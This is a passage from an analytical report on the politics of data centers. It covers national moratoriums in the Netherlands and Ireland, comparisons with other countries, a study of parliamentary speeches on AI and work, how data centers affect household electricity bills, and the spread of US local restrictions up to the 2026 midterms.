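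On December 15, the day before the council's vote, the parties forming the next government promised to tighten the rules. They argued that the largest data centers used too much of the country's renewable energy for what they contributed. On February 16, 2022, the housing minister, Hugo de Jonge, halted new data centers that would cover more than 10 hectares and draw at least 70 megawatts. The order, published as Staatscourant's *Voorbereidingsbesluit hyperscale datacenters* (2022), limited the halt to nine months and exempted Hollands Kroon and Het Hogeland, two municipalities that national plans had marked as preferred locations. Het Hogeland's executive objected to its exemption that summer, according to Omroep Het Hogeland's *Gemeentebestuur maakt bezwaar tegen kabinetsbesluit over bouw hyperscale-datacenters* (2022).

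In the March municipal elections, Leefbaar Zeewolde, a local party that opposed Meta's plan, doubled its seats to 10 of 19. Its leader credited the data center issue, according to NL Times' *Facebook data center dealt a blow with Zeewolde election results* (2022). He had an obvious reason to say so, but the explanation is plausible because the election came only three months after the rezoning. A member of parliament from a governing party soon asked de Jonge whether the result was one reason he now wanted to be rid of the project. The questions are reprinted with his answers in de Jonge (2022).

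On March 22 the Senate asked the government to block construction. Deutsch reported for Reuters that Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party and the Christian Democrats voted against the motion. A majority in the lower house made a similar demand a week later, and Meta suspended the project within an hour, according to DutchNews' *Facebook puts Zeewolde data centre plan on hold after protests* (2022).

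The local election may have helped to stop Meta, but it can't explain the national halt, which de Jonge had ordered a month earlier. He also had less power over the project than the motions implied. In the Eerste Kamer's *Brief van de Minister voor Volkshuisvesting en Ruimtelijke Ordening* (2022), a letter to the Senate that June, he reported that he could not currently use planning law to block it. He did, however, refuse to sell the state's land.

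De Jonge renewed the halt while the government prepared permanent rules (Staatscourant, 2023). The dispute resumed in October 2026, when the public broadcaster NOS reported that data centers accounted for a third of the electricity capacity customers had requested. In *Het NOS-bericht ‘Een derde aangevraagde stroom komt van datacenters’*, Dassen (2026) asked ministers how much of the country's data center capacity large American companies controlled. In November, *Motie van het lid Beckerman over ook kleinere datacenters* (Beckerman, 2026) proposed extending the moratorium to smaller sites. Beckerman argued that more capacity would not make the Netherlands digitally independent if American companies used most of it.

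The Dutch cabinet supports the European Commission's plan to triple data center capacity in the EU but has not said how much of it the Netherlands should host, according to *Kabinet blijft vaag over uitbreiding datacenters in Nederland* (Monterie, 2026). The cabinet also wants stricter European rules on data centers' energy and water use, according to *Kabinet wil strengere Europese regels voor datacenters* (Hartholt, 2026).

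### Ireland: a national grid under strain

Large American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, and many built data centers around Dublin. The country's statistics office, the CSO, has measured data centers' share of metered electricity since 2015.

| Year | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
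| Share (percent) | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 11 | 14 | 18 | 21 | 22 | 23 |

Total electricity consumption rose by 8,386 gigawatt-hours over the decade, and data centers accounted for 6,423 of them, or 77 percent. By 2025 data centers used more than all the country's urban households, which used 18 percent of the total.

The share had been climbing for years, but data centers became a national issue only in 2021, after the grid began to run short of electricity. In the 15 months before September 2021, the electricity market operator issued seven alerts about tight supply, compared with 11 in the previous ten years. The energy regulator warned of rolling blackouts. On September 29 the Social Democrats, a small opposition party, asked the lower house for a moratorium on new data centers until the government had studied their effects.

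The transcript, Dáil Éireann's *Data Centre Moratorium* (2021), shows that the party linked data centers to many older complaints. Its members said data centers would raise household bills, undermine climate targets and take construction workers away from housing. They were especially harsh about Eamon Ryan, the Green minister responsible for energy. Sinn Féin, the largest opposition party, supported the motion, according to BreakingNews.ie's *Data centre debate*. Ryan conceded that circumstances had changed since the government set out its policy in 2018, as RTÉ reported, but the government did not adopt a moratorium.

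In November 2021 Ireland's energy regulator told the grid operators to offer a data center a connection only if this was consistent with the needs of the electricity system. They had to consider whether the site was in a congested area, could generate its own power and could cut its demand on request. William Fry's *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections* notes that the regulator considered a moratorium inappropriate and contrary to government policy, yet its criteria were so strict that they had the same effect. Legislators never had to vote on a ban, but data centers' electricity consumption still nearly doubled between 2021 and 2025, because companies with existing connection contracts could keep building and expanding.

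County councillors had less success. In June 2021, three months before the debate in parliament, Duff, Kearns and Edge (2021) proposed limiting the number of data centers in South Dublin. The council voted for a ban in 2022, but a junior minister overturned it as contrary to national policy, according to *South Dublin County Council Passes Motion on Data Centre Moratorium* by People Before Profit, the left-wing party that had proposed the ban. In September 2025 the council could only ask the government for a national moratorium. The Echo's *Housing or data centres are the bleak choices* reports that 21 of the 36 councillors present backed a version that exempted sites running entirely on renewable energy. A councillor from Fine Gael, one of the governing parties, replied that data centers brought in €20 million a year locally.

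Ireland's general election of November 2024 was the first real opportunity to campaign on the grid alerts, which began after the previous election, in February 2020. In March 2024, the Labour Party had called for a halt to data center development and accused Fine Gael of ignoring the problem (*Fine Gael showing their colours on data centre developments*, 2024). Fianna Fáil, the other large governing party, proposed only to encourage data centers to supply waste heat to community projects. Environmental groups asked every candidate to support a moratorium. But two days before the vote, *Ireland election 2024* (Dwyer, 2024) found that climate change had not featured prominently in the campaign. Housing and the cost of living dominated it, and Fianna Fáil and Fine Gael stayed in power.

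Labour has since tied data centers to the housing shortage. Its *Homes or home pages* (2025) cites a senior official's warning that there might not be enough energy for new housing if data centers kept expanding at the same rate. Leicht describes this way of attaching AI to an existing grievance, although here housing and data centers really do compete for the same grid.

On December 12, 2025, Ireland's regulator began allowing new data center connections again. According to DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026), data centers that need more than about 10 megawatts must provide generation on or near the site and meet at least 80 percent of their annual demand from new renewable sources. Energy Connects' *Ireland Ends Moratorium on New Power Links to Data Centers* adds that operators must be able to send power back to the grid. Ireland restricted data centers for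 four years and then changed course through regulatory decisions, without a new law or an election fought on the subject.

### Singapore and Luxembourg

Singapore's government stopped approving new data centers in 2019 with almost no public argument. The city-state has little land and generates nearly all its electricity from imported gas, and data centers were using about 7 percent of that electricity by 2020. In 2022 the government ended the pause and invited companies to compete for a small amount of new capacity, judging them partly on energy efficiency. The following year it chose four proposals with a combined capacity of about 80 megawatts.

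In Singapore, opponents and disappointed companies had few places to take a complaint, because the state owns most of the land, national agencies decide on sites and power, and the People's Action Party has governed since 1959. The country's decision had some influence abroad. The Irish Social Democrats cited it in 2021, along with Dutch building halts that were then only local.

In Luxembourg, Google bought land near the village of Bissen in 2017 for a data center that the economy ministry had sought. Critics objected to its likely use of water and electricity. *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (Miklian, 2026) mentions that the project stayed suspended for years while Google kept its options open, and that it became an issue in local politics. It did not lead to a national halt, perhaps because a suspended project gives opponents little to stop and leaves supporters with few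 results to point to.

### Britain and Chile

Local disputes in Britain reached the national government because ministers can take over planning decisions. The Labour government that took office in July 2024 classed data centers as critical national infrastructure and later created "AI Growth Zones" with easier access to power and planning permission. Ministers approved large sites at Abbots Langley and Iver, near London, after local councils had refused them. Two campaign groups challenged the Iver approval in court, and in January 2026 the government conceded that it had erred in assessing the environmental effects. The Conservatives had also tried to attract data centers while in office, so opponents of a site could expect little help from either of the two largest parties.

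In Chile, the main concern was water. Residents of Cerrillos, a district of Santiago, campaigned from 2019 against a Google data center that would have drawn heavily on groundwater during a long drought. An environmental court partly reversed the project's approval in February 2024, and Google said it would start again with an air-cooled design. President Gabriel Boric's government responded to the industry's growth with a national plan to attract data centers and direct them to suitable places. Crime and immigration dominated the late 2025 presidential election.

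### Which conditions go with early national attention

The table compares the six countries. The electricity shares are approximate except for Ireland's.

| Country | Data centers' share of electricity | Land | Electoral system | Who issues permits | First national limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 7 percent (2020) | Very scarce, mostly state-owned | Plurality, one dominant party | National agencies | 2019 |
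| Ireland | 14 percent (2021) | A lesser concern than the grid | Proportional | County councils; a national regulator sets grid rules | November 2021 |
| Netherlands | 3 percent (2021) | Scarce farmland, partly state-owned at Zeewolde | Proportional, many parties | Municipalities and provinces | February 2022 |
| Luxembourg | Low | Scarce | Proportional | Municipalities, with ministerial approval of zoning | None |
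| Britain | 2 to 3 percent | Protected countryside around London | Plurality | Local councils; ministers can take over | None |
| Chile | Low | Water a greater concern | Proportional for congress, separately elected president | Environmental authorities and municipalities | None |

A single data center can strain a small national grid. One that draws 100 megawatts all year uses 876 gigawatt-hours. That is 2.7 percent of Ireland's metered consumption in 2025 and roughly 13 percent of Luxembourg's, but only about 0.3 percent of Britain's and 0.02 percent of U.S. consumption. This helps to explain why Ireland and Singapore acted early, though a small grid isn't enough to prompt action if nobody builds data centers, as in Luxembourg.

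Data centers used only about 3 percent of the Netherlands' electricity, so the country doesn't fit a simple rule based on national shares. But they were concentrated in a few places. Masson and colleagues report that Liander, the regional grid operator, had warned of overload around Hollands Kroon after the first very large site arrived. Land also mattered more than in Ireland. De Jonge's order cited competing needs for housing, farming, nature and energy projects. A large building in open farmland is also easy to see and photograph.

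Proportional representation is associated more with open conflict over data centers than with early limits on them. It gave the Dutch Party for the Animals and the Irish Social Democrats seats from which they could force a debate, and larger parties then had to respond. But Singapore was the first to impose limits, without such parties, and Luxembourg, which has proportional elections, imposed no national limit.

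The level of government that issues permits has a similar effect. Where municipalities or counties decide, residents can attend meetings and vote councillors out, and a national party can object to the local decisions. Singapore's agencies gave residents and parties no such opportunities. But local control doesn't guarantee that residents win, since ministers in Ireland and Britain overruled councils that wanted to keep data centers out.

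Of these conditions, a shortage that a national body had to manage is most closely associated with early political attention. The shortage was mainly of electricity in Ireland and Singapore, and of both electricity and land in the Netherlands. Electoral rules and local permits then affected how publicly people argued about it. Six countries are too few to test this properly, especially since they drew notice because of a halt or dispute. A better test would include countries where data centers grew quickly and nobody objected.

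### AI in 33 parliaments

Debates about AI itself became more common after ChatGPT appeared. Chueri and Törnberg examined 1,514,950 speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They searched for terms related to AI and automation in many languages and found 19,411 candidate speeches. They then used a language model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, to pick out the 5,317 that connected the technology to work, for example to jobs, wages, skills or surveillance of employees. The model also recorded whether each speaker presented AI as a threat to workers or an opportunity for them, and what the speaker wanted done. It could give two answers to each question, and the researchers did not show it the speaker's party.

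Human coders checked whether the model had correctly identified speeches about AI and work. The main coder agreed with the model on 97.8 percent of 538 speeches. A second coder checked 190 speeches chosen for their difficulty and agreed with the model on 85.8 percent.

The share of candidate speeches that concerned work rose from 18.0 percent in 2023 to 33.8 percent in early 2026. Over the same period, as noted earlier, candidate speeches rose from 1.06 to 1.70 percent of all speeches. Speeches about AI and work therefore roughly tripled as a share of the total, from 0.19 percent to a still small 0.57 percent.

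Parties differed little in how often they raised AI and work, but widely in whether they described AI's effect on work as a threat or an opportunity. About nine in ten radical-left speeches with a clear diagnosis described a threat. Among speeches by liberal, conservative, Christian-democratic and radical-right parties, 80 to 86 percent described an opportunity, though about a third also mentioned a threat. Social democrats mentioned both about equally, and greens leaned toward threat.

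Across all parties, the most common response was to encourage adoption and investment, with 55.2 percent of mentions. Regulation or restriction accounted for 21.8 percent, training for 20.6 percent, and compensation for workers who lose out for only 2.3 percent. Greens divided about evenly between investment and regulation. Within regulation, the largest topic was protecting copyright and creative work, at 36.1 percent, followed at a distance by the control of workers by algorithms, at 13.0 percent. Wilson would expect writers, musicians and publishers to be heard sooner than workers who might lose their jobs to AI, because the former were organized and could already point to a loss, while most of the latter didn't yet know they were at risk.

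The study covers only full sessions of the lower or single chamber, in parliaments whose records the researchers could obtain speech by speech. Its figures for 2026 stop in April, before much of that year's campaigning in the United States. The comparison between governing and opposition parties can't show that taking office changes what a party says, because parties that favor AI may differ from others in ways the model doesn't capture.

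The count can also miss debates about hardware. It includes a debate about grid connections or farmland only if someone mentions AI or automation, so a parliament could spend an afternoon on a dispute like the one over Zeewolde without the debate being counted. In their speeches about AI and work, American legislators tended strongly to emphasize opportunity in the same years that residents across the United States were organizing against data centers.

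## American data centers: from council meetings to state elections

Data centers first became a political issue in the United States in northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of them. By 2023 they supplied 30 percent of Loudoun County's general fund revenue and had allowed the county to cut its property tax rate significantly, according to WTVR's *Backlash to data centers prompts political upset in northern Virginia*. Officials in neighboring Prince William County wanted similar revenue. In November 2022 the county's Board of Supervisors amended its land-use plan to allow up to 27 million square feet of data centers beside the Manassas battlefield (Potomac Local, 2023). The project, called the Digital Gateway, covered more than 2,000 acres of farmland.

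Residents objected to the noise, the look of the buildings and the new high-voltage lines. On June 20, 2023, Deshundra Jefferson, a political newcomer who sided with them, beat the board's chair, Ann Wheeler, in the Democratic primary. Jefferson got only 52 percent of the vote, but *Gainesville, Brentsville absentee voters fueled Jefferson's upset win* (Kiser, 2023) reports that turnout was higher and her margins were wider in two western districts, in the part of the county where data centers had the most impact. That pattern is better evidence of why she won than the candidates' explanations. Wheeler denied that she had lost only because of her position on data centers, NBC Washington (2023) reported.

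The opponents did less well in the general election that November. Both candidates for chair opposed the Digital Gateway, and Jefferson won. But all four Democratic supervisors who favored data centers kept their seats, three of them against challengers who opposed data centers, according to DCist. The outgoing board approved the Digital Gateway in December. A judge voided that decision in August 2025 because the county had not given proper public notice.

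### Two refusals that did not stop construction

In June 2025 Pima County, Arizona, agreed to sell 290 acres outside Tucson to Beale Infrastructure for a data center campus called Project Blue. The developer wanted Tucson to annex the land so that the campus could use city water. AZ Luminaria's *Tucson City Council rejects Project Blue amid intense community pressure* (2025) describes weeks of public anger over water and secrecy, including nondisclosure agreements. The local electric utility had already asked for a 14 percent rate increase, and council member Paul Cunningham saw no way to guarantee that other customers wouldn't pay for part of the project's power.

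On August 6 the council voted unanimously to end negotiations. *Motions Adopted Under Aug. 6, 2025, Study Session Item 8/Project Blue* (City of Tucson, 2025) shows that the council also began work on rules for large water users and data centers. But the city controlled only the annexation and the water, and construction went ahead on the site, which was in the county. *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply* (Kunichoff, 2026) reports that Beale expects to finish the first phase by the end of 2028. The company that owns the site's wells has state permits to pump about 31 million gallons of groundwater a year. Public debate has moved to Marana, Sahuarita and Cochise County.

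Saline Township, Michigan, a farming community of 2,277 people, lost a dispute over a data center in court. Related Digital wanted to build the $7 billion center for Oracle and OpenAI on 575 acres. The township board refused to rezone the land in September 2025, and the developer and the landowners sued for "exclusionary zoning", claiming that the township had unfairly limited what owners could do with their property.

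The Saline Township board settled within weeks. Planet Detroit (2025) lists payments of $8 million for fire services, $4 million for farmland preservation and $2 million for a community fund. The company also promised to fix neighbors' wells if its operations dried them up, according to WEMU's *Saline Township approves consent agreement for rejected data center* (2025). The township's attorney said the vote did not mean the board supported the project.

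ClickOnDetroit's *Saline Township residents frustrated after zoning vote blocks referendum* (2026) explains that in January 2026 the board rezoned the land and then reversed itself, because the court settlement was enough for construction to proceed. This left residents who wanted a referendum with nothing to vote on. In May the township treasurer resigned in tears over death threats, according to 404 Media's *Township Leader Resigns in Tears Over OpenAI Data Center Death Threats*. Baumgartner and Jones emphasize critics who lose in one venue and look for a better one, but in Saline the developer did this, and the small township had little prospect of outspending it in court.

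### Taxes and jobs

Developers offer host communities tax revenue, construction work and a small number of well-paid permanent jobs. In Lordstown, Ohio, one company wanted to build a $3.6 billion campus on 133 acres of industrial land. *AI is powering Trump's economy, but American voters are getting worried* (Niquette and Cook, 2025) describes an offer of millions of dollars in property taxes, $10.8 million for water infrastructure and about 1,600 construction jobs at peak. The finished campus would have 120 full-time employees earning an average of more than $84 an hour, or about $175,000 a year.

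The council president, Robert Bond, did not think the 120 jobs offered justified tying up so much industrial land, even though the region had lost 40 percent of its manufacturing jobs in two decades. A 78-year-old retiree told the council that he couldn't afford a bigger electric or water bill. According to the mayor, the candidates' positions on such projects decided four council races that November.

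Jobs are the weaker part of the industry's case because data centers create few permanent ones relative to the investment. The Lordstown investment comes to $30 million per permanent job. Project Blue, also a $3.6 billion investment, promised 3,000 construction jobs but only 180 permanent ones, or $20 million per permanent job, according to Western Water's *Tucson rejects $3.6B data center proposal* (2025).

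The tax revenue can be substantial, as Loudoun's budget shows. Related Digital estimated that its project in Saline Township would quadruple annual property tax revenue from about $754,000, according to Saline Summit's *Saline Township Major Data Center Project to Proceed*. Critics reply that governments give some of this money back. Jefferson complained that Prince William was luring data centers with discounted tax rates, and Ohio exempts them from its sales tax. The revenue also goes mainly to the host community, while the cost of supplying power can fall on customers hundreds of miles away.

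### The elections of November 2025

Data centers became an issue in state campaigns because of electricity prices, which could worry even people who lived far from a building site. On November 4, 2025, Democrats won in three states after campaigning on those prices.

Georgia voters elect the commission that regulates the state's utilities. Two Democrats, Peter Hubbard and Alicia Johnson, unseated Republicans on the commission with nearly 63 percent of the vote each. Democrats had not won a statewide election for a state-level office in Georgia since 2006 (Amy 2025, *Georgia Democrats win big over GOP incumbents*). Hubbard accused the state of offering technology companies "sweetheart deals" while residents paid much higher rates (Goldman 2025, *The under-the-radar factor that helped Democrats win*).

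Republicans called the result a fluke. Turnout was only 30 percent of that in the 2024 presidential election, and city elections in Atlanta and elsewhere had drawn Democrats to the polls. But the Democrats also won Columbia County, a suburban area near Augusta where Trump had taken 62 percent of the vote a year earlier. Turnout in Atlanta can't explain that win, though many Columbia County Republicans may have stayed home.

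Anger over bills probably mattered in Georgia, but data centers had not caused most of the increases. Georgia Power had raised bills six times in recent years to pay for natural gas and construction, including the building of two nuclear reactors. Voters had more reason to link data centers to future bills. Days before the new commissioners took office, the old commission approved 10 gigawatts of new power resources, about 90 percent of it for expected data centers. Its staff had initially recommended approving only about 3 gigawatts without further conditions, according to the environmental group NRDC's *Georgia Commission OKs Largest-Ever Energy Request Dominated by Speculated Data Centers*.

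Electricity bills in New Jersey rose by about 20 percent in June 2025, and energy costs featured heavily in both parties' advertising there and in Virginia, according to E&E News' *Energy prices seize spotlight in Virginia, New Jersey races*. Mikie Sherrill, the Democratic candidate for governor of New Jersey, promised to freeze rates. In Virginia, Abigail Spanberger said she would make data centers pay their "fair share". Her Republican opponent attacked her reliance on solar and wind power, while the Republican in New Jersey blamed eight years of Democratic control. The parties argued about who had caused the increases, and neither defended high bills.

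The issue probably did not decide either race for governor. Fox News' *How Spanberger won Virginia governor* reports that two-thirds of Spanberger's voters said they were voting to oppose President Trump. In New Jersey, only 5 percent of likely voters named electric and utility costs as the state's top problem, compared with 36 percent for taxes and 21 percent for affordability, according to the Rutgers-Eagleton Poll's *Majority of Voters Cite Taxes or Affordability as New Jersey's Top Problems* (2025). Some who answered "affordability" were probably thinking of their electricity bills.

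The elections affected what governors worked on. Sherrill declared an emergency over electric bills on January 20, 2026, according to New Jersey 101.5's *New NJ governor declares emergency on electric bills* (2026). But governors have limited power over PJM Interconnection, which runs the electric grid in all or part of thirteen states, including New Jersey and Virginia. In April, Spanberger and a bipartisan group of other governors asked PJM to make data centers pay for the energy and infrastructure they need, according to the Office of the Governor of Virginia.

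### How a data center can raise a household's bill

A data center can affect other customers' electricity bills through the capacity market, grid costs, and how regulators divide costs among customers.

In a capacity market, grid operators pay power plants to be available when demand peaks. PJM holds an auction in advance, and the most expensive offer it needs to accept generally sets the price for all the plants. Because PJM buys enough capacity to meet forecast demand, data centers that nobody has built yet can raise the price, including for customers in states with few data centers.

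PJM's capacity price rose from $28.92 per megawatt per day for the year beginning June 2024 to $269.92 for the following year. For a household that accounts for 3 kilowatts (0.003 megawatts) of the required capacity, the annual cost rises from about $32 (0.003 × $28.92 × 365) to about $296, or $22 more a month if its supplier passes on the whole increase. PJM's independent market monitor estimated that without existing and expected data centers, the 2025–26 auction would have cost $9.3 billion less than its $14.7 billion total.

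A new data center can raise or lower what households pay for the grid. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year on its power lines and sells 20 million megawatt-hours, so the lines cost $50 per megawatt-hour. A household that uses 9 megawatt-hours a year pays $450 toward them. Then a data center opens and uses another 4 million megawatt-hours a year.

| Case | New grid costs per year | Data center pays | Household pays |
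|---|---|---|---|
| No data center | None | Nothing | $450 |
| Cheap connection, same rate for everyone | $100 million | $183 million | $412.50 |
| Expensive connection, same rate for everyone | $400 million | $233 million | $525 |
| Expensive connection, data center covers its own costs | $400 million | $400 million | $450 |
| Expensive connection, discounted rate of $30 per megawatt-hour | $400 million | $120 million | $576 |
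| Utility expands the grid, but the data center never opens | $400 million | Nothing | $630 |

If everyone pays the same rate, the household gains when the new costs are below $200 million a year, because the data center then pays more than the costs it adds. If they are higher, the household loses unless regulators assign more of the cost to the data center. The last row shows a risk that arises because developers may plan more sites than they build. Kansas, Michigan and Delaware have sought protection through measures such as minimum bills or long-term contracts, which make a large customer pay even if it uses less electricity than it promised.

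### What happened to prices

The most careful national estimate is that data centers slightly lowered household electricity rates between 2015 and 2024. Simply comparing states could mislead, because developers may choose states where they expect cheap power. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, therefore looked for something that affected where companies built but was not otherwise connected to electricity prices. They chose the length of each state's highways in the 1947 interstate plan, because data centers need fiber-optic cables, which tend to follow those highways. They also adjusted for population and economic output, which highways affect too.

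By this method, 10 percent more data center capacity reduced average residential rates by about 0.4 percent, because a new customer helps pay for lines and plants that already exist (second row of the table). Watten and colleagues calculate that data center growth reduced the average household's rates by 6 percent from 2019 to 2024, but that figure uses their estimate for the whole decade. Their separate estimate for 2019–2024 is half as large and implies a fall of about 3 percent.

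The size of the effect depends heavily on the highway method, since ordinary comparisons within states show almost no effect. Highway mileage may also reflect a state's area or how densely it is settled, which could affect the cost of its grid. Two of the three researchers work for EPRI, a research institute that utilities help fund. Still, none of their main estimates shows that data centers raised residential rates. Virginia, which has the most data centers, had increases close to the national average.

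The study's data end in 2024, and the evidence of rising costs comes mostly from the PJM region after that. Customers began paying PJM's higher capacity price in June 2025, the month New Jersey's bills jumped. Bloomberg Government's *Election Shocks Underscore Power Bills as New Political Risk* (2025) attributes much of the increase in PJM's power costs to data centers. The Hill's *Electricity prices surge to the forefront of NJ governor's race* (2025) also cites the shortage of new supply connecting to the grid. Watten and colleagues warn that shortages of gas turbines and transformers could reverse their result. The two sets of findings are compatible, since data centers probably reduced average rates while the grid had spare capacity and raised them in PJM once capacity became scarce.

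### If belief moved opinion

Many people worried about data centers' effect on their electricity bills in places with no good evidence of one. By August 2026, Brookings had cited a national survey in which 77 percent expressed this worry. Yet a year earlier, even voters in New Jersey, where the link between data centers and bills was among the strongest, disagreed about the cause. *Poll finds NJ is split on who to blame* (Biryukov 2025) reports that they spread the blame among utilities, the governor, legislators, power generators and the federal government. Candidates and campaigners probably helped turn a general complaint about bills into a complaint about data centers. That supports Leicht's argument that AI becomes salient by attaching to older grievances.

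If opposition depends more on what people believe about prices than on measured prices, it should spread well beyond the regions where data centers have raised costs, and cheaper power may not end it. Companies would also gain less than they hope from promising to cover their own costs. Seven large technology companies signed a White House pledge on electricity rates in March 2026, and local governments kept rapidly adopting restrictions. This is weak evidence, since opposition might have grown even faster without the pledge, and residents had little reason to trust a promise before seeing results.

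Data centers could still raise bills in the future. In Tucson, Cunningham was worried about power plants and lines that the utility had yet to build. An average of past rates can rule out the claim that data centers had already raised bills everywhere, but it can't show whether he was right.

Opponents also complain about more than their bills. *The Infrastructure Divide* (Koyama, Chen and Saxena, 2026) used a language model to classify 798 Reddit posts about data centers. Among the arguments against data centers, 42.8 percent concerned the use of resources such as water and electricity, and 34.2 percent concerned secrecy and the way companies and officials choose sites, which lower rates would not address. Reddit users aren't a representative sample of residents, but people in Tucson made the same two complaints.

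### How local restrictions spread

Local restrictions on data centers were rare until 2025 and common a year later. Miklian assembled a list of 2,191 data center projects from four public sources and matched them by county to 603 local restrictions adopted in 445 counties between January 2017 and October 2026. Local governments adopted 534 of these restrictions in 2026, 58 in 2025 and 11 from 2017 through 2024.

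The sources recorded no project in 256 of the 445 counties. Councils there apparently acted in advance, after watching disputes elsewhere. Still, 27 percent of counties with a recorded project adopted a restriction, compared with 10 percent of the others.

Miklian followed counties month by month until they adopted their first restriction. In the six months beginning with a project's announcement, the monthly chance of adoption was 1.76 percentage points higher than in counties where no project had been announced. Over six months, that adds up to about 10 extra adoptions per 100 counties. In the next six months, the difference was only 0.38 points. The study compared counties in the same calendar month, so the national surge of 2026 doesn't explain the difference.

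The evidence that restrictions spread between neighboring counties is weaker than the phrase "strong proximity spillover effect" in Miklian's abstract suggests. Among neighboring counties where the same opposition group was active, he estimated that a county's monthly chance of adopting a restriction was 5.76 percentage points higher in the three months after its neighbor acted. But this estimate rests on five adoptions, and its 95 percent interval runs from −1.22 to 12.73 points, so the data are also compatible with no effect. For counties that shared a group but not a border, the estimate was 1.41 points, and that interval also includes zero.

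Local news helped people find out about projects, but Miklian could not show that it led to more restrictions. By the month of the announcement, journalists had covered the project in 60 percent of counties with at least three local outlets and in 40 percent of those with fewer. Over the next five months, counties with and without coverage adopted restrictions at nearly the same rate (11 of 82 and 10 of 82).

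By October 2026, construction had started on 16 percent of projects in counties that adopted a restriction within six months of the project's announcement, compared with 47 percent of other projects. Most of this gap reflects timing, because 86 of the 110 projects in the first group were less than a year old. After adjusting for the month of announcement and project size, Miklian estimates the difference at 7.89 percentage points, with an interval that again includes zero.

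Organized opposition didn't have the effect Miklian expected either. Construction had started on 17 of the 71 projects where residents had acted before the restriction, but on only 1 of the 39 where the sources recorded no such action. Residents may organize mainly after a company has applied for permits, when a pause on new applications comes too late to stop the project. When Birmingham, Alabama, paused applications for large data centers in March 2026, it exempted two projects already going through the permit process.

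Miklian could not assign restrictions to counties at random, so he can't establish that a restriction stopped a project. A developer with money trouble might cancel a site that the council was also about to restrict. Of 24 canceled projects in counties with early restrictions, 10 were recorded as canceled before the restriction. He also matched records by county, although a city's moratorium doesn't bind a site outside the city limits. The main search for restrictions ran from May to July 2026, so the list may have missed some that had expired by then.

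### The fracking precedent

Towns had imposed similar restrictions in the early 2010s, when many banned fracking, the injection of fluid into rock to release gas. Fedor Dokshin's 2016 study of New York, as Miklian summarizes it, found that campaigns for local bans succeeded more often where people feared drilling close to home and where gas leases promised income to only a few property owners. Ion Bogdan Vasi and colleagues found in *No Fracking Way!* (2015) that local screenings of the documentary *Gasland* contributed to protests in the states above the Marcellus Shale gas field, and that these protests contributed to local moratoriums.

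Dokshin's finding suggests that data centers should be easier to oppose than gas wells. A gas company may lease land from many families in a town, giving each a reason to defend drilling, but a data center developer usually buys from only a few owners. Threatening to build elsewhere doesn't help the developer either, since its opponents want it to leave. Vasi and colleagues' result may help explain restrictions in counties without a project, since people can learn to fear a technology from a film or a news report as well as from a neighbor.

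Fracking also shows that states can respond to local bans in opposite ways. New York's highest court upheld local bans in June 2014, and the governor's administration announced a statewide ban that December. Voters in Denton, Texas, banned fracking in November 2014, and the Texas legislature overrode the ban six months later.

### State politics in 2026

State legislatures have the same choice with data centers. Miklian counts 438 state bills on the subject, 399 of which had their latest action in 2025 or 2026. The total is a poor guide to how many had a chance of passing. Some states might also use such laws to take decisions away from councils. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium.

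Statements by governors and candidates are clearer evidence of a change, because several of them had supported data centers. Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat, issued an order with new rules for data centers after his Republican opponent criticized him as too friendly to technology companies. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican under attack from his Democratic opponent, endorsed an "audit" of data center development. Brookings lists New York among the places that had turned to moratoriums, pauses or audits by August.

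In Ohio, both candidates for governor supported a pause on new data centers. Amy Acton, the Democrat, proposed a "conditional moratorium" in July 2026. In August, Vivek Ramaswamy, the Republican, called for a halt until the state passed new legislation, according to Keith (2026), in *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines*. Ramaswamy said property taxes were the only concern voters raised more often than data centers.

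In April, all four council members up for election in Festus, Missouri, lost by 30 points or more, a week after the council advanced a data center project, according to *Missouri Incumbents Voted Out a Week After Ignoring Public Pressure* in the conservative outlet The Western Journal. In Michigan, by contrast, residents who tried to recall officials over data center votes struggled to get the question on the ballot, according to Figueroa Nogueira (2026), in *Residents and officials feeling powerless in Michigan data center fights*.

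Data centers quickly became an issue in Michigan's congressional primaries. William Lawrence, a Democrat who won his primary in August 2026, told Keith that his campaign hadn't been thinking about data centers a year earlier. Companies then proposed four in his district, and voters kept bringing them up. *Michigan Voters Just Sent a Resounding Message About Data Centers* (Perkins, 2026) reports that opponents of data centers also won primaries for the state legislature and attorney general. Abdul El-Sayed, who narrowly won the Democratic primary for the US Senate, had held a rally outside the Saline site, though data centers weren't the main theme of his campaign.

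On October 2, John James, the Republican candidate for governor, spoke outside the same site (Jackson, 2026, *Governor's race hits Saline Township, site of massive data center project*). The project, which the township board had rejected a year earlier, was by then under construction.

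## The 2026 US midterm elections

In a Politico poll of February 2026, nearly half of respondents expected data centers to become a local campaign issue within five years. By that fall, candidates for governor and the US Senate were campaigning on them. Forecasts for the midterms had varied. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, predicted that local opposition would sway some races, and Fortune (2025) mentioned observers who thought data centers could become a populist wedge issue. One analyst expected only "background music". On election day, *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) called the midterms the first test of voter sentiment on the AI race.

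Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3, and local voters opposed data centers in almost every ballot measure about them. There is strong evidence that most voters disliked data centers, but much weaker evidence that this changed who won.

### Opposition by Election Day

Opposition to local data centers grew quickly in the year before the vote. In a September 2025 poll cited by Fortune, 44 percent of Americans would have welcomed a data center nearby, so at most 56 percent could have been against one. By the following spring, seven in ten opposed an AI data center in their community, according to a Gallup survey cited in Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). Newsweek dates the survey to May, while *The Midterms' Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson* (Slade, Stockton and colleagues, 2026) dates it to March. Gallup may have published the results some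 weeks after the interviews.

In August, University of Massachusetts researchers found that 65 percent of the people they surveyed opposed a local data center and about one in nine favored one. They describe the survey in *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026). In the November exit polls, which are surveys of people who have just voted, 76 percent opposed a local data center. The increase since August may be smaller than it looks, because about a quarter of the August sample took neither side.

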